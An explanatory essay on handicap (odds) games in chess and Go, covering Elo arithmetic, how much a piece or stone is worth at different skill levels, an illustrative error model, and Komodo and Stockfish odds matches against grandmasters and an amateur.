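# How much a capability advantage is worth: evidence from handicap games

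## Ratings, handicaps and what "proportional" means

A handicap, or odds, is a disadvantage that the stronger player accepts at the start of a game to give the weaker player a fair chance. In chess, the stronger player usually removes one or more of their own pieces. In Go, the weaker player puts extra stones on the board before the stronger player's first move. In both games, the stronger player can also take less time to think. Handicaps are older than numerical ratings. Nineteenth-century chess players graded amateurs by the handicap each needed against a master, so a "rook player" was someone who needed a rook.

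Those players used handicaps as a measuring tool. Handicaps can also help show how large a starting disadvantage a far more capable agent can overcome, and whether that disadvantage grows in proportion to the gap in capability, so that twice the gap is worth twice the handicap. Chess and Go suit these questions because ratings measure the gap, and the disadvantage can be counted in pieces, stones or minutes. Both games also have engines (programs that play the game) far stronger than any person, so they offer a much wider range of gaps than human players alone.

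### The Elo rating

Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised the rating system that most of chess now uses. The United States Chess Federation adopted it in 1960 and the International Chess Federation, FIDE, in 1970. An Elo rating measures playing strength, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their expected score, which is the average result per game, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. An expected score of 0.75 can therefore mean winning three of every four games and losing the fourth, or winning half the games and drawing the rest.

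National federations such as the Irish one, in the Irish Chess Union's *Basic Rating Formulae*, use a standard formula. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For a lead of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so E = 1/1.316, or about 76%. For 400 points, E = 1/1.1, or about 91%. For 1,000 points, 10^(−2.5) is about 0.003, so E is about 99.7%.

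Rearranging the formula gives E/(1 − E) = 10^(D/400). The left-hand side is the ratio of the two players' expected scores, and every 400 points of rating difference multiplies it by ten. Only the difference matters, not where it falls on the scale, so a 2400 player facing a 2000 player has the same expected score as a 1400 player facing a 1000 player.

Only differences between ratings are meaningful. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), a study of programs playing the board game Hex, points out that adding the same constant to every rating leaves all the predictions unchanged. It set zero at perfect play, which no player can exceed. FIDE (2023) calls its own scale "an arbitrary one". A player rated 3000 is therefore not "twice as strong" as one rated 1500, and any claim about proportionality has to be about rating gaps.

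### Why ratings cannot settle the matter by themselves

At large rating gaps, the favourite's expected score is so close to 100% that widening the gap barely changes it. A player who leads by 1,000 points should drop about one point in 317 games, and a player who leads by 1,400 points about one in 3,160. In a hundred-game match, the most likely result for either player is a hundred wins, which would not distinguish one from the other. FIDE's conversion tables round the favourite's expected score to 100% for any gap above 735 points. For a perfect score, FIDE calls the implied rating difference "necessarily indeterminate" and lists a notional 800 points.

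Real results depart from the formula, and even small departures matter a great deal at the top of the curve. In *The Elo rating system*, the statistician Sonas (2011) compared FIDE's predictions with 1.54 million rated games from 2007 to 2010. Favourites with a lead of 700 to 900 points scored between 98% and 100%, so luck puts no obvious cap on the stronger player's score in chess. In the middle range, favourites scored less than predicted, with a lead of 240 points yielding about 76% instead of 80%. Throughout the data, they performed as if the true gap were about five-sixths of the nominal one.

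A reader who commented on the article suggested that the cause was FIDE's rule at that time of treating every gap above 400 points as exactly 400 when it updated ratings. This capped the favourite's expected score at 92%, so strong players who scored higher than that against much weaker ones gained points that their play did not justify. FIDE removed the cap in October 2025 for players rated 2650 or more. *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) gives Sonas's figures for 199 games between January 2022 and April 2023, in which players rated 2600–2799 scored 96.5% against opponents rated below 2000. The gap exceeded 600 points in every game, but in FIDE's table a score of 96.5% corresponds to a gap of only a little over 500. An occasional draw or blunder is enough to make that difference, so a near-perfect score is a poor guide to how much stronger the favourite is.

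More games would help with all of this, but not with the deeper problem, which is circularity. Equal rating gaps give equal expected scores because the formula defines them that way. Suppose player A scores 76% against B, and B scores 76% against C. The formula multiplies the ratios of points won to points lost (3.16 × 3.16 = 10), which implies that A scores 91% against C. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, call this property additivity and show that a game can lack it even when its players form a clear order from best to worst. In an example like theirs, A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. A is the best player because A has the advantage over both opponents. But over 100 games per pairing, A collects 110 points and B collects 140, so the Elo method ranks B above A. On results from real games, including chess and the video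 game StarCraft II, Bertrand and colleagues got better predictions from a model that gives each player two numbers instead of one.

So results from even games can't show whether 400 points of skill are worth as much at the top of the scale as at the bottom, because an answer is already built into the rating formula. Testing this requires a quantity from outside the rating system.

### What the stronger player gives away

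Handicaps provide that quantity. A knight handicap removes the same piece at every level of play, and the Elo formula has no term for it.

Each side in chess begins with a king, a queen, two rooks, two bishops, two knights and eight pawns. The king has no point value, because losing it ends the game. Players conventionally value a pawn at 1 point, a knight or bishop at 3, a rook at 5 and the queen at 9, which makes 39 points in all. These values are a rule of thumb for exchanges during play, and they fit the endgame better than the starting position, where the rooks are blocked by their own pawns. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), from the team behind the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, uses slightly different values for the engine's odds games, with a rook at 4.6, a knight at 3.0, the two bishops together at 7.0 and the queen at 9.0.

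In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Black has the advantage of moving first, so in an even game White receives compensation points called komi, usually 6.5 under Japanese and Korean rules and 7.5 under Chinese rules. The half point prevents ties. In the smallest handicap, Black moves first and White receives no komi, except perhaps half a point to break ties. In larger handicaps, Black starts with two or more handicap stones already on the board, customarily up to nine. *Elo Win Probability Calculator*, a web page on chess and Go ratings, treats these stones as the rough counterpart of missing pieces in chess, since both change the starting position to give the two sides equal chances.

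The remaining resource is time. The time control sets how long each player may think, from a few minutes for the whole game in blitz to about 10 to 25 minutes in rapid and an hour or more in classical play. "3+2" means three minutes plus two seconds for every move made. For a classical game with at least one player rated 2400 or above, FIDE requires at least 120 minutes per player, assuming the game lasts 60 moves; it rates faster games under separate regulations. Time can be the handicap, as when one player has one minute and the other has five. Every other handicap game is also played at some time control, and an estimate of what a knight is worth is hard to interpret without knowing which one.

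### Break-even and performance ratings

Lecture notes from the University at Buffalo explain that an advantage in material translates into expected score along the same S-shaped curve as an advantage in rating, so some amount of one should cancel some amount of the other. The notes add that the steepness of the curve for material depends on how strong the players are. The number of rating points a knight is worth therefore has to be found by playing games.

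The result of such a test is a break-even rating, the rating at which an opponent scores 50% against a particular player giving a particular handicap. For example, a master rated 2200 might play many games without a rook, with opponents rated near 1400 scoring 40% against her, those near 1500 scoring 50% and those near 1600 scoring 60%. Her break-even rating at rook odds would be 1500, so the rook would be worth 700 rating points to her. The handicap also avoids the problem of near-perfect scores. The master would win almost every even game against a 1500 player, but removing her rook brings the score close to 50%, where each game provides the most information.

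Players rarely have hundreds of games at every level, so they often report a performance rating instead, which is the rating that would be expected to produce a player's results against a particular set of opponents. Someone who scores 6 out of 8 against opponents with an average rating of 1500 has scored 75%. FIDE's table converts 75% into a lead of 193 points, so the performance rating is 1693. In handicap games, the performance rating of the player who gives the handicap is an estimate of the break-even rating.

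The estimate can be a bad one. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports five games in which the engine started without both knights. It won one, drew three and lost one, so its performance rating equals its opponents' average rating, 1743. One of the draws was caused by a computer crash in a position that the human would probably have lost. If that game counts as a win for the engine, the score becomes 60% and the performance rating 1813, which is 70 points higher. The report's guess at the break-even rating against established adult players is higher still, closer to 2000, because three of the five games were against children of 12 or 13 whose ratings lagged behind their strength.

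### Three things that "proportional" can mean

More capability might bring a proportional increase in the chance of winning, in the margin of victory, or in the resources that the stronger player can give away and still win.

A player's chance of winning cannot keep growing in proportion to their advantage, because it cannot exceed 100%. The ratio of the two players' expected scores grows tenfold for every 400 points of rating difference, but only because the rating scale is defined that way.

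The margin of victory has no such ceiling, at least in Go, where the game ends with a count of points. Chess has only wins, draws and losses. Even in Go, the margin can be a poor measure of the difference in strength, because a player who cares only about winning will give up points for safety once ahead, and so may beat a weak opponent and a strong one by the same two points.

Resources are what handicap games measure. An invented example shows how far the three can part. A program for a Go-like game improves in steps of 400 rating points while its opponent stays the same:

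| Program's rating lead | Expected score from an even start | Average margin from an even start | Handicap at which the game is even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 points | none |
| 400 | 91% | 12 points | 3 stones |
| 800 | 99% | 24 points | 5 stones |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 36 points | 6 stones |

Measured by expected score, the last improvement was nearly worthless. Measured in points, it was worth as much as the first, and in stones, a third as much. These results are consistent. In an even game, the opponent has to contest the whole board, which gives the program many chances to gain. With six stones in place, the same opponent can play safe and prevent the complications in which the program would have come out ahead. Other numbers are equally possible, including a handicap that keeps growing while the margin stays the same.

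Strict proportionality in resources would mean that the break-even handicap H equals k × D, where D is the rating gap and k is the same constant for every pair of players. It would fail if each further 400 points of rating gap added less to the handicap than the last (diminishing returns), or if points beyond some level added nothing (a threshold). It would also fail if a 400-point gap between beginners were worth a different handicap from a 400-point gap between masters.

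People who need a quick estimate tend to assume that a piece is worth the same number of rating points whoever is playing. For example, the Leela team's guide to the difficulty of its challenges equates one point of material with roughly 70 rating points, which makes a knight worth about 210 and a queen about 630.

European Go ratings rest on the opposite assumption. Amateur Go grades run from about 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 7 dan, and by convention one grade equals one handicap stone. The European Go Database's *EGF Official ratings system* uses a formula derived from Elo's. The weaker player's expected score is 1/(e^(*D*/*a*) + 1), less a small correction against deflation, where *D* is the rating gap. The equivalent of *a* is constant in Elo's formula, but the European system varies it with the player's rating because, according to the European Go Database,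 stronger players are more consistent. A 20 kyu player should win about 40% of games against an opponent one grade stronger, and a top amateur only about 20%. In the chess formula, those scores correspond to rating gaps of about 70 and 240 points. If one grade equals one stone at every level, a stone is worth more than three times as many Elo points among the best amateurs as among near-beginners.

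## What the same handicap is worth at different levels of human play

Larry Kaufman, an American grandmaster and co-author of the chess engine Komodo, argued that the number of rating points a missing piece is worth depends on how strong the players are. *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, by titotal, quotes his estimates. When Kaufman was rated about 2400, he estimated that he would break even giving a knight to a player rated around 1800, which made the knight worth about 600 points to him. He thought that an 1800 player could probably give a knight to a 1400, a 1400 to an 1100, and an 1100 to a 900. He put the knight at around 1,000 points when the weaker player is close to an international master (the title below grandmaster, at a rating of roughly 2400), and at perhaps 50 points among average eight-year-olds.

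These are one expert's estimates. Kaufman based the figure of 600 on the great many knight-odds games he had played with his students, though he gave no scores. The smaller figures are his judgement about games between other people, so they have less support. The remark is also old. Wikipedia's *Talk:Handicap (chess)/Archive 1* has a copy next to comments from July 2008, and it calls him an international master.

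In *Human odds games*, koedem (2019) asked a computer-chess forum how to set fair handicaps between people with known ratings. Kaufman replied that, at ten minutes per player plus five seconds a move, an opponent rated about 1800 was even with him when he gave knight odds. The rating was about 1600 for rook odds, 1400 for two knights, 1200 for rook and knight, and 1000 for queen odds.

He also offered a general rule for games of 15 minutes plus ten seconds a move. When two players' ratings average 2000, a pawn makes up for a rating gap of 100 points, a knight for 500 and a rook for 700. These values scale with the square of the average rating. At an average of 3000, a knight is therefore worth 1.5² × 500, or 1,125 points, and at an average of 1000 it is worth a quarter of 500, or 125.

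François Labelle, who wrote the *Elo Win Probability Calculator*, fitted a smooth curve to Kaufman's estimates and to the results of some handicap matches. On his curve, a pawn is worth 26.59 × e^(R/1020) rating points, where R is the players' rating. The table applies all three sets of numbers to the same pairs of players. For Labelle's curve, it counts a knight as three pawns.

| Players | Average rating | Kaufman's original estimate | Kaufman's 2019 rule | Labelle's curve |
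|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 against 900 | 1000 | 200 | 125 | 213 |
| 1400 against 1100 | 1250 | 300 | 195 | 272 |
| 1800 against 1400 | 1600 | 400 | 320 | 383 |
| 2400 against 1800 | 2100 | 600 | 551 | 625 |
| about 3400 against 2400 | 2900 | about 1,000 | 1,051 | 1,370 |

Every column rises at least fivefold from top to bottom. Labelle used Kaufman's numbers to build the curve, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. Kaufman's two versions are close for strong players but differ by more than a third for weak ones, where he had the least experience. The flat rate of 70 points per pawn in the Leela team's guide matches Labelle's curve only for players rated about 1000.

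### Human games that could test the chess estimates

Chess federations rate only games from the normal starting position, so their databases hold no results at knight odds, and the evidence comes from a handful of matches. Kaufman recalled that Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, played blitz handicap games against the international master Lawrence Trent. He thought Carlsen won when giving two pawns and lost when giving a rook. If Carlsen was rated about 2850 and Trent about 2400, the gap was 450 points. For such a pair, Kaufman's rule values two pawns at about 345 points and a rook at about 1,200, so it predicts both winners correctly.

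By the same rule, a knight is worth about 860, far more than the gap, yet Kaufman guessed that a knight might have been a fair handicap between the two. The speed of the games may explain part of the discrepancy. Kaufman noted that Bobby Fischer sometimes gave masters even a knight in blitz. At a slower pace, Garry Kasparov beat a British businessman by 2½ to 1½ while giving two pawns in each game, though any estimate from four games has a wide margin of error.

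In a separate study of material imbalances, Kaufman used the plentiful records of ordinary games and compared their results with what the players' ratings predicted. But a player who is a knight down mid-game has often given it up for something, such as an attack or several pawns, while a player who starts without a knight gets nothing in return. Kaufman restricted which games he counted, but accepted that this could not remove every bias.

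*A Pawn is as Strong as the Hand that Holds It* gives another estimate, from the nineteenth century, which equated knight odds with betting odds of 5 to 1. A 5-to-1 ratio of expected scores corresponds to 280 rating points, which is Kaufman's value for players rated about 1200. The 5-to-1 figure was recalled from an old book and its source is uncertain, so it carries little weight.

The data on time handicaps are much better. On the chess server Lichess, tournament players can "berserk", which means giving up half their clock time. An analysis of such games estimated that a player who does this at 4+2 performs 156 points below their rating, and that a player with only a quarter of the time would perform about 343 points below it. The second halving therefore lowers performance by 187 points, more than the first. However, the 4+2 estimate is a single figure, so it doesn't show whether a master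 loses more than a beginner.

### Stones and ranks in Go

Go, unlike chess, has a large record of rated handicap games at almost every amateur level. Its amateur ranks also serve as a handicap scale, much as "rook player" did in chess. A 3 dan who gives a 1 dan two stones should win half the games.

Professional ranks are much closer together than amateur ones. The European Go Database provisionally sets a professional 1 dan equal to an amateur 7 dan and spaces professional ranks 30 rating points apart, compared with 100 for amateur ranks. One professional rank is therefore worth about a third of a stone, and the whole range from 1 to 9 dan covers less than two and a half stones.

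The European scale sets 1 dan at 2100 and spaces ranks 100 points apart, so 10 kyu is 1100 and 6 dan is 2600. These are not Elo ratings, because the chance of winning with a 100-point advantage changes with level. The European system first tried to capture that change with the formula described earlier and its table of values for *a*. Dave de Vos, a Dutch amateur who posts as "gennan", says in the forum discussion *New EGF algorithm implemented* that the original curve was "more like a guess", because little data existed in 1996.

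By 2020 the federation had two decades of results. The European Go Federation's *Rating System Commission* (2020) proposed a new curve to match the win rates that players had actually produced, using De Vos's analysis. A notice on the European Go Database's *The official database of Go tournaments in Europe* dates the change to April 4, 2021. In the open-source library skillratings, the current formula for player A against player B is

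E(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(β(B) − β(A))), with β(r) = −7 × ln(3300 − r)

Here *r* is a player's European rating and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula becomes easier to read as a ratio of expected scores:

E(A)/E(B) = ((3300 − rating of B) / (3300 − rating of A))^7

The chance of winning depends on how far each player's rating is from 3300. A 9 kyu is 2,100 points away and a 10 kyu is 2,200, so the 9 kyu's odds are (2200/2100)^7, or about 1.38 to 1, and the 9 kyu should win 58% of even games. A 6 dan is 700 points away and a 5 dan is 800, so the 6 dan's odds are (800/700)^7, or about 2.55 to 1, and the 6 dan should win 72%. The last column of the table converts these chances into ordinary Elo points.

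| Players one rank apart | European ratings | Stronger player's chance in an even game | Elo value of one rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 kyu against 30 kyu | −800 and −900 | 54% | 29 |
| 9 kyu against 10 kyu | 1200 and 1100 | 58% | 57 |
| 1 dan against 1 kyu | 2100 and 2000 | 64% | 97 |
| 6 dan against 5 dan | 2600 and 2500 | 72% | 162 |
| 7 dan against 6 dan | 2700 and 2600 | 75% | 187 |

If one rank is one stone, the same stone is worth nearly three times as many Elo points at 6 dan as at 10 kyu. The corrected curve is flatter than the old one, but the difference between levels remains. Under the old curve, a 6 dan had about a 78% chance of beating a 5 dan, and a 9 kyu had about a 66% chance of beating a 10 kyu.

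The formula adds 100 × (H − 0.5) to the weaker player's rating, where H is the number of handicap stones. It subtracts 0.5 because a "one-stone" handicap only lets Black move first without giving White komi, an advantage worth about half a stone. For example, a player rated 1850 who takes five stones against a player rated 2400 is treated as if rated 1850 + 450, or 2300. The remaining gap is 100 points, and the weaker player should win about 32% of the games.

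Actual handicap games support this treatment. *Revised European go ratings* (gennan, 2017) found a win rate close to 50% across European handicap games when the number of stones matched the rating gap. The figures were noisier than those for even games, and badly mismatched handicaps were rare. The Go server OGS compared its own handicap games with the European ones in *2020 Rating and rank tweaks and analysis* (2020) and judged its handicaps "not too bad". OGS expected White to keep a slight edge because Black receives stones only for full ranks of difference.

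The agreement arises partly because the European system includes handicap games in its ratings. It includes them because they help keep ratings and ranks in line, according to the European Go Database. If a group of players gave too few stones, they would win those games, gain points and move up until they gave the right number. But the handicap rule doesn't determine win rates in even games, and those win rates are why a stone is worth more Elo points among stronger players.

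A participant in the discussion of the new algorithm raised the subtler objection that inaccurate ratings make results look more random than they are. In his invented example, players rated 200 points below their opponents win 20% of the time. If a fifth of those pairs are really equal in strength, the weaker players in the remaining pairs win only 12.5% of the time. He then simulated ordinary rating fluctuations, found a spread of 44 points for players rated around 2000, and concluded that the effect was negligible. Players whose ratings are wrong by several ranks could still distort results across large rating gaps.

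Other organisations value a stone very differently. Labelle calculated that the American Go Association assumes about 270 Elo points per stone at every level, which he considers far too much for weak players. By his figures, the Go server KGS uses 148 points for players from 30 to 5 kyu and 226 for players from 2 dan up, while another server, IGS, uses about 50 at every level. In the two systems where the value varies, KGS and the European one, it rises with strength.

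Professional games provide a check independent of European ratings. Labelle cites a finding that one point of komi shifts Black's share of wins by 3.1 percentage points. He counts a stone as 14 points of territory and extrapolates, boldly by his own account, to about 302 Elo per stone. The European formula, extended to professional ratings, gives about 270 Elo for the stone between 2800 and 2900 and about 350 for the stone between 2900 and 3000. The two methods agree well, given how rough both are.

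### How errors reduce the value of a handicap

In the remark that titotal quotes, Kaufman put the pattern down to blunders: at lower levels, the weaker of the two players more often gives away a piece by mistake. A simple model, purely illustrative, shows how much this can matter. Suppose that every chess game ends with a margin, measured in pawns, for the player who received the handicap:

margin = handicap − skill difference + random error

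The skill difference is the number of pawns the stronger player gains in an average game. The random error follows a bell curve centered on zero. Its spread is the standard deviation, so about two-thirds of games end within one spread of the expected margin. The stronger player wins if the margin is positive and loses if it is negative, with no draws.

Now take two equally skilled players and give one of them three extra pawns' worth of material, or about a knight.

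| Error spread (pawns) | Chance of winning with the extra material | Value of the handicap in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | about 85 |
| 3 | 84% | about 290 |
| 1.5 | 98% | about 650 |

The material lead is three pawns in every row. Later mistakes can easily outweigh it when the error spread is ten pawns, but when the spread is one and a half pawns, the leader has to be quite unlucky to lose.

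Running the model in reverse also gives the spread that each of Kaufman's estimates implies. A knight worth 50 points among eight-year-olds implies a spread of about 17 pawns, almost half of a full army. A knight worth 200 points implies a spread of about four pawns, and one worth 600 implies 1.6. For an international master against a player 1,000 points stronger, the spread is about 1.1 pawns. The same calculation with the European Go formula gives a spread of about five stones at 10 kyu and 1.7 at 6 dan.

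Real errors are less regular than the model assumes. In chess, most moves lose nothing and an occasional one loses a queen, and a player who is ahead can reduce the risk by exchanging pieces. The spreads are therefore a rough summary of how erratic the players are. The model does account for the effect of time, though, since less thinking time should mean more errors and a lower value for the same handicap. That would explain why a knight seems to be worth less in blitz than in slower games. It also fits the European Go Database's finding that results are less consistent in games with less than 30 minutes per player, which the database does not count.

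### When extra material does not help

A large material advantage can be worth very little to the weakest players. If a knight is worth 50 rating points to an eight-year-old, a child who starts a knight ahead of an equal opponent should score only 57%. That would be about as much as a grandmaster gains from moving first. *A Pawn is as Strong as the Hand that Holds It* cites a score of 55% for White in the grandmaster tournaments of 1957, which is worth about 40 points.

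titotal often lost to a much stronger father as a child, even when the father played without his queen. As an adult with an estimated rating of 1100, titotal won nine games out of ten against a top engine at the same odds. The engine was a far better player than the father, but the person with the extra queen had learned not to lose pieces for nothing. titotal draws the general lesson that players need a certain understanding of a game before they can use an advantage in resources.

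Uri Blass, who took part in koedem's discussion, described more extreme cases. He could beat some children with only a knight, a bishop and his pawns against a full set of pieces, which is 14 points of material against 39. He could beat the very weakest with only his pawns, because the children did not capture them and eventually let one reach the far side of the board and become a queen. The model can reproduce the first result only if Blass gains the equivalent of more than 25 pawns over an average game.

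The lower threshold for using a resource is therefore gradual for players who make ordinary mistakes. In the model, a three-pawn handicap is still worth about 28 Elo points even with a spread of 30 pawns. A bigger handicap also helps. With a spread of ten, a player given nine extra pawns would win 82% of games against an equal. The limit is sharper for players who do not yet know what their pieces are for, and extra pieces help them little.

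### Diminishing returns or a stretched scale

The same numbers look like diminishing returns to skill, and the material a player can give away is clearly not strictly proportional to the rating lead. By Kaufman's original estimates, a player who leads by 100 rating points can give away about 1.5 points of material around a rating of 1000, half a point around 2100, and only 0.3 points above international master level.

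But the model produces this pattern without any diminishing returns. The players break even when the handicap equals the difference in skill, so each extra pawn of skill lets the stronger player give away exactly one more pawn, however large or small the errors are. Only the number of rating points per pawn of skill varies. A player who is three pawns better than an opponent leads by 85 Elo points if the spread is ten pawns, and by 650 if it is 1.5. This is because ratings measure how reliably one player beats another, and among consistent players a small difference in skill is enough to win reliably.

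If that is right, handicaps should add up. If a 2400 player can give a knight to an 1800 player, who can give a knight to a 1400 player, then the 2400 player should be able to give the 1400 player two knights. Kaufman's separate estimate of the opponent's rating for a two-knight handicap was also 1400. A third knight should lower the opponent's rating to 1100, and his estimate for a queen, conventionally worth three knights, was 1000. Kaufman may have derived some of these estimates from the others, so their agreement may not be independent evidence that handicaps add up.

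Go gives a better test. Players one rank apart differ by one stone by convention, but that doesn't guarantee that players four ranks apart need four times the handicap. The European handicap games suggest that they do, to within the half stone that moving first is worth, though those games also feed into the ratings. Across the amateur range, stones behave like a unit of constant size, unlike Elo points.

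Some of the variation comes from how the rating scale is set. A 2023 proposal to FIDE recommended compressing ratings between 1000 and 2000 into the range from 1400 to 2000, which would raise the weakest players' ratings by almost 400 points. US Chess refers to a FIDE rating adjustment in 2024. The proposed formula would change Kaufman's pairing of 1400 against 1100 into 1640 against 1460. The gap that a knight makes up would fall from 300 points to 180, with no change in how the two people play. For 1800 against 1400, the gap would fall from 400 to 240, and for 2400 against 1800, only from 600 to 520, so the contrast between levels would grow.

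Europe's Go ratings also changed when the federation recalculated them in 2021. A 1 kyu with 1992 points became a 1 dan with 2068, the federation's rating manager explained in an email that jlt and gennan discussed in *EGF Rating System Commission Report 2020*.

If Kaufman's values also hold between equals, an eight-year-old who starts with an extra knight should score 57% against an equal, and a player rated 2100 should score about 97%. This difference would remain however a federation scaled its ratings. It shows that a resource gains value as its owner becomes more skilled, but not that a strong player gained less from the last hundred hours of practice than a beginner did from the first hundred. Testing for such diminishing returns would require measuring what went into the skill, such as hours of study or computing power, as well as the handicap that the skill could overcome.

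The Go formula does imply a limit on how large a handicap skill can overcome. As a player's rating approaches 3300, their expected score in an even game against anyone rated lower approaches 100%. *EGF Rating System Commission Report 2020* (gennan, 2020) uses that rating, which corresponds to 13 dan, as a rough stand-in for perfect play. On that assumption, a perfect player could give a world champion, at about 10 dan, only three or four stones.

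The distance to 3300 is infinite in Elo points, because each halving of the gap adds about 843 points. A player who rose from 3000 to 3150 would gain those 843 Elo points and one and a half stones. The next 843 would add three-quarters of a stone, and the 843 after that less than two-fifths. Each Elo point is therefore worth fewer stones as a player approaches 3300, and the total gain in stones is limited. The 3300 figure is an extrapolation from European tournament games, nearly all of them between players rated at least 500 points below it.

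## Ordinary chess engines giving odds to people, 2016–2023

Chess engines extend the test to much larger gaps in skill, because without a handicap even the best grandmasters lose almost every game against them. From 2015, Kaufman and his colleagues ran handicap matches between Komodo and grandmasters. They changed some of Komodo's settings for these games, but had designed it, like the other leading engines of the time, to win from the normal starting position.

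### Komodo against grandmasters

Hikaru Nakamura, then one of the world's top ten players, played Komodo in January 2016. In *Nakamura vs. Komodo*, Kaufman announced four games at 45 minutes plus 15 seconds a move, each with a different handicap. The game records in ChessBase's *WSJ on odds chess match Nakamura vs Komodo* (2016) list Nakamura at 2787 and Komodo at 3368. For that gap, the Elo formula gives Nakamura an expected score of about 3% without a handicap. With the handicaps, he drew the first three games and lost the fourth, so Komodo won the match 2½–1½.

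The handicaps were small by Komodo's own evaluation. It started 1.5 pawns behind as Black without the pawn on f7, beside its king, and 0.65 behind as White without the matching pawn on f2. Giving up a rook for one of Nakamura's knights put it 1.44 behind. In the fourth game Nakamura made four opening moves in a row, a handicap Kaufman ranked between the two pawn handicaps. Nakamura's score of 37.5% corresponds to a gap of about 90 rating points, so the handicaps made up for roughly 490 of the 581 points between the players. By Kaufman's rule, 490 points is about two pawns at this level. That is more than Komodo's evaluations, but four games are too few to conclude much from the difference.

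All of Nakamura's points came from draws. At handicaps of this size, grandmasters could draw with Komodo fairly easily but found it extremely hard to win, according to *Komodo Defies Odds vs Mikhalevski*, published the day before the match. An extra pawn often isn't enough to force a win in chess, even when it is enough to avoid losing.

Two extra pawns could be enough for a grandmaster to beat an engine. ChessBase's *Komodo 9 odds matches against GMs* describes a 2015 match in which Neuman, a grandmaster rated 2468, drew twice at that handicap and then won three games in a row. He had found that he could build a solid pawn structure, exchange pieces and win the endgame. When Komodo then gave him only the f7 pawn, he lost in 34 moves.

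In September 2018 Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, France's top player, faced a different version, Komodo Monte Carlo, which chose moves by their estimated chance of winning. An earlier form of it had tied with Nakamura at odds that June. Pete's *Vachier-Lagrave To Play Komodo In Man-vs-Machine Odds Chess* gives the time control as 15 minutes plus two seconds a move. Vachier-Lagrave lost 4–2, with three losses, two draws and a win, as he recounts in *Devilish lizard!*.

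| Match and time control | What Komodo gave | Grandmaster's result |
|---|---|---|
| Nakamura, 2016, 45+15 | f7 pawn, with Nakamura moving first | draw |
| | f2 pawn | draw |
| | rook for a knight | draw |
| | four opening moves in a row | loss |
| Vachier-Lagrave, 2018, 15+2 | f7 pawn and two opening moves in a row | loss |
| | queen for a rook and a knight | loss |
| | f2 and g2 pawns | draw |
| | knight for a pawn | loss |
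| | rook and a pawn for a knight | win |
| | seven knights against queen, two rooks and two bishops | draw |
| Smerdon, 2020, 15+10 | knight | five wins, one loss |

Vachier-Lagrave had thought he was a huge favourite with two extra pawns. In the game where he had a knight for a pawn, he refused to repeat moves for a draw because he wanted to prove that the material should win, and he lost because of the second-rate moves he then played. He won only one game, by forcing play early and exchanging pieces.

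David Smerdon, an Australian grandmaster, beat the engine Komodo 5–1 at knight odds in April 2020. Doggers, in *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds*, calls it the first formal match on record in which a grandmaster took a knight from any opponent in rapid chess. Smerdon had Black in all six games, and Komodo started without each of its knights in turn. In *Knight Slays Dragon*, Smerdon put the rating gap at 900 points, which would give Komodo an expected score of about 99.5% from an even start. About three-quarters of the people who made predictions expected Komodo to win, and very few expected a close match. Smerdon suspected that people had considered only the rating gap or only the knight.

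He had not played a serious game since 2017, and he lost the first game after giving back the extra piece with an opening blunder. From then on he tried to simplify the position, even when other moves were objectively stronger. In the second game he gave up one pawn to exchange queens and another to exchange a pair of rooks. For the second day he had prepared the Stonewall Dutch, an opening in which Black's pawns block the centre, which gives the engine fewer chances for tactics. He won all three games with it, two of which lasted 85 and 103 moves.

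Five points out of six is 83%, which corresponds to a lead of 280 rating points. Added to the 900-point gap, that makes the knight worth about 1,180 points. Kaufman's rule gives a similar value, about 1,090, for players rated 3400 and 2500. But six games are too few for a precise estimate. Five wins in six games are statistically compatible with any winning chance from about 36% to 99.6%, so the knight could be worth anywhere from 800 to 1,850 points.

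Kaufman concluded that a full knight was too much to give a grandmaster at this speed. *Komodo vs. GM Lenderman match; "Almost a knight"* (Kaufman, 2020) describes the next match, in which he offered Alex Lenderman slightly less. About two years earlier, Lenderman had lost 2–1 to Komodo with two extra pawns. Kaufman thought his prospects were much better this time because a knight is worth about four pawns in the opening. Those earlier results put the fair handicap for a grandmaster in rapid chess between two pawns and a knight.

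A newer version, Komodo Dragon, came closer to even results when playing without a knight. Picado (2021), in *Komodo Dragon vs GM Wirig knight odds match*, reproduces a tie-break game from its match with the grandmaster Anthony Wirig at 15+10, which was also a draw. Ben Finegold, another grandmaster, won his first game with an extra knight the following January. Picado (2022), in *Komodo Dragon vs GM Ben Finegold knight odds match*, wanted to move such matches to 10+5, where he believed the engine would be an even match for a grandmaster.

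Reducing the engine's thinking time helped the human player less. Copeland's *Komodo Beats Erenburg In Time Odds Match* describes a match that Komodo won against the grandmaster Sergey Erenburg, even though he had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, thirty times as much as Komodo, and five other concessions.

### An amateur against Stockfish

Komodo's opponents were among the best players in the world. In a 2023 experiment, titotal, an amateur rated about 1100, played Stockfish 14, a free engine with an estimated rating of 3549. With a gap of 2,449 points, the Elo formula gives titotal about one chance in 1.3 million in an even game. titotal thought the true chance was probably much lower, about the same as that of stumbling on a bug in the program.

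In Lichess's board editor, titotal removed pieces from Stockfish's side and then played the position against the site's strongest computer level, which searched for one second per move, up to 22 moves deep.

At queen odds, titotal won nine games out of ten and lost the other by blundering a queen. At two-bishop odds, titotal alternated losses and wins over four games, starting with a loss. Rook odds were far harder, and titotal lost about 20 games before drawing one, then needed about 30 more to win one. A few games at knight odds were hopeless.

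The method at queen odds was to play safely, leaving no piece unprotected and checking each move for simple tactics, and to exchange pieces whenever possible. On the conventional count, titotal began with 39 points of material against 30, a lead of 30%. If both sides lose all their bishops and knights, the count is 27 to 18, a lead of 50%. If the rooks go as well, it is 17 to 8. The lead stays at nine points, but Stockfish has fewer and fewer pieces to set traps with. Smerdon had followed the same plan at a much higher level.

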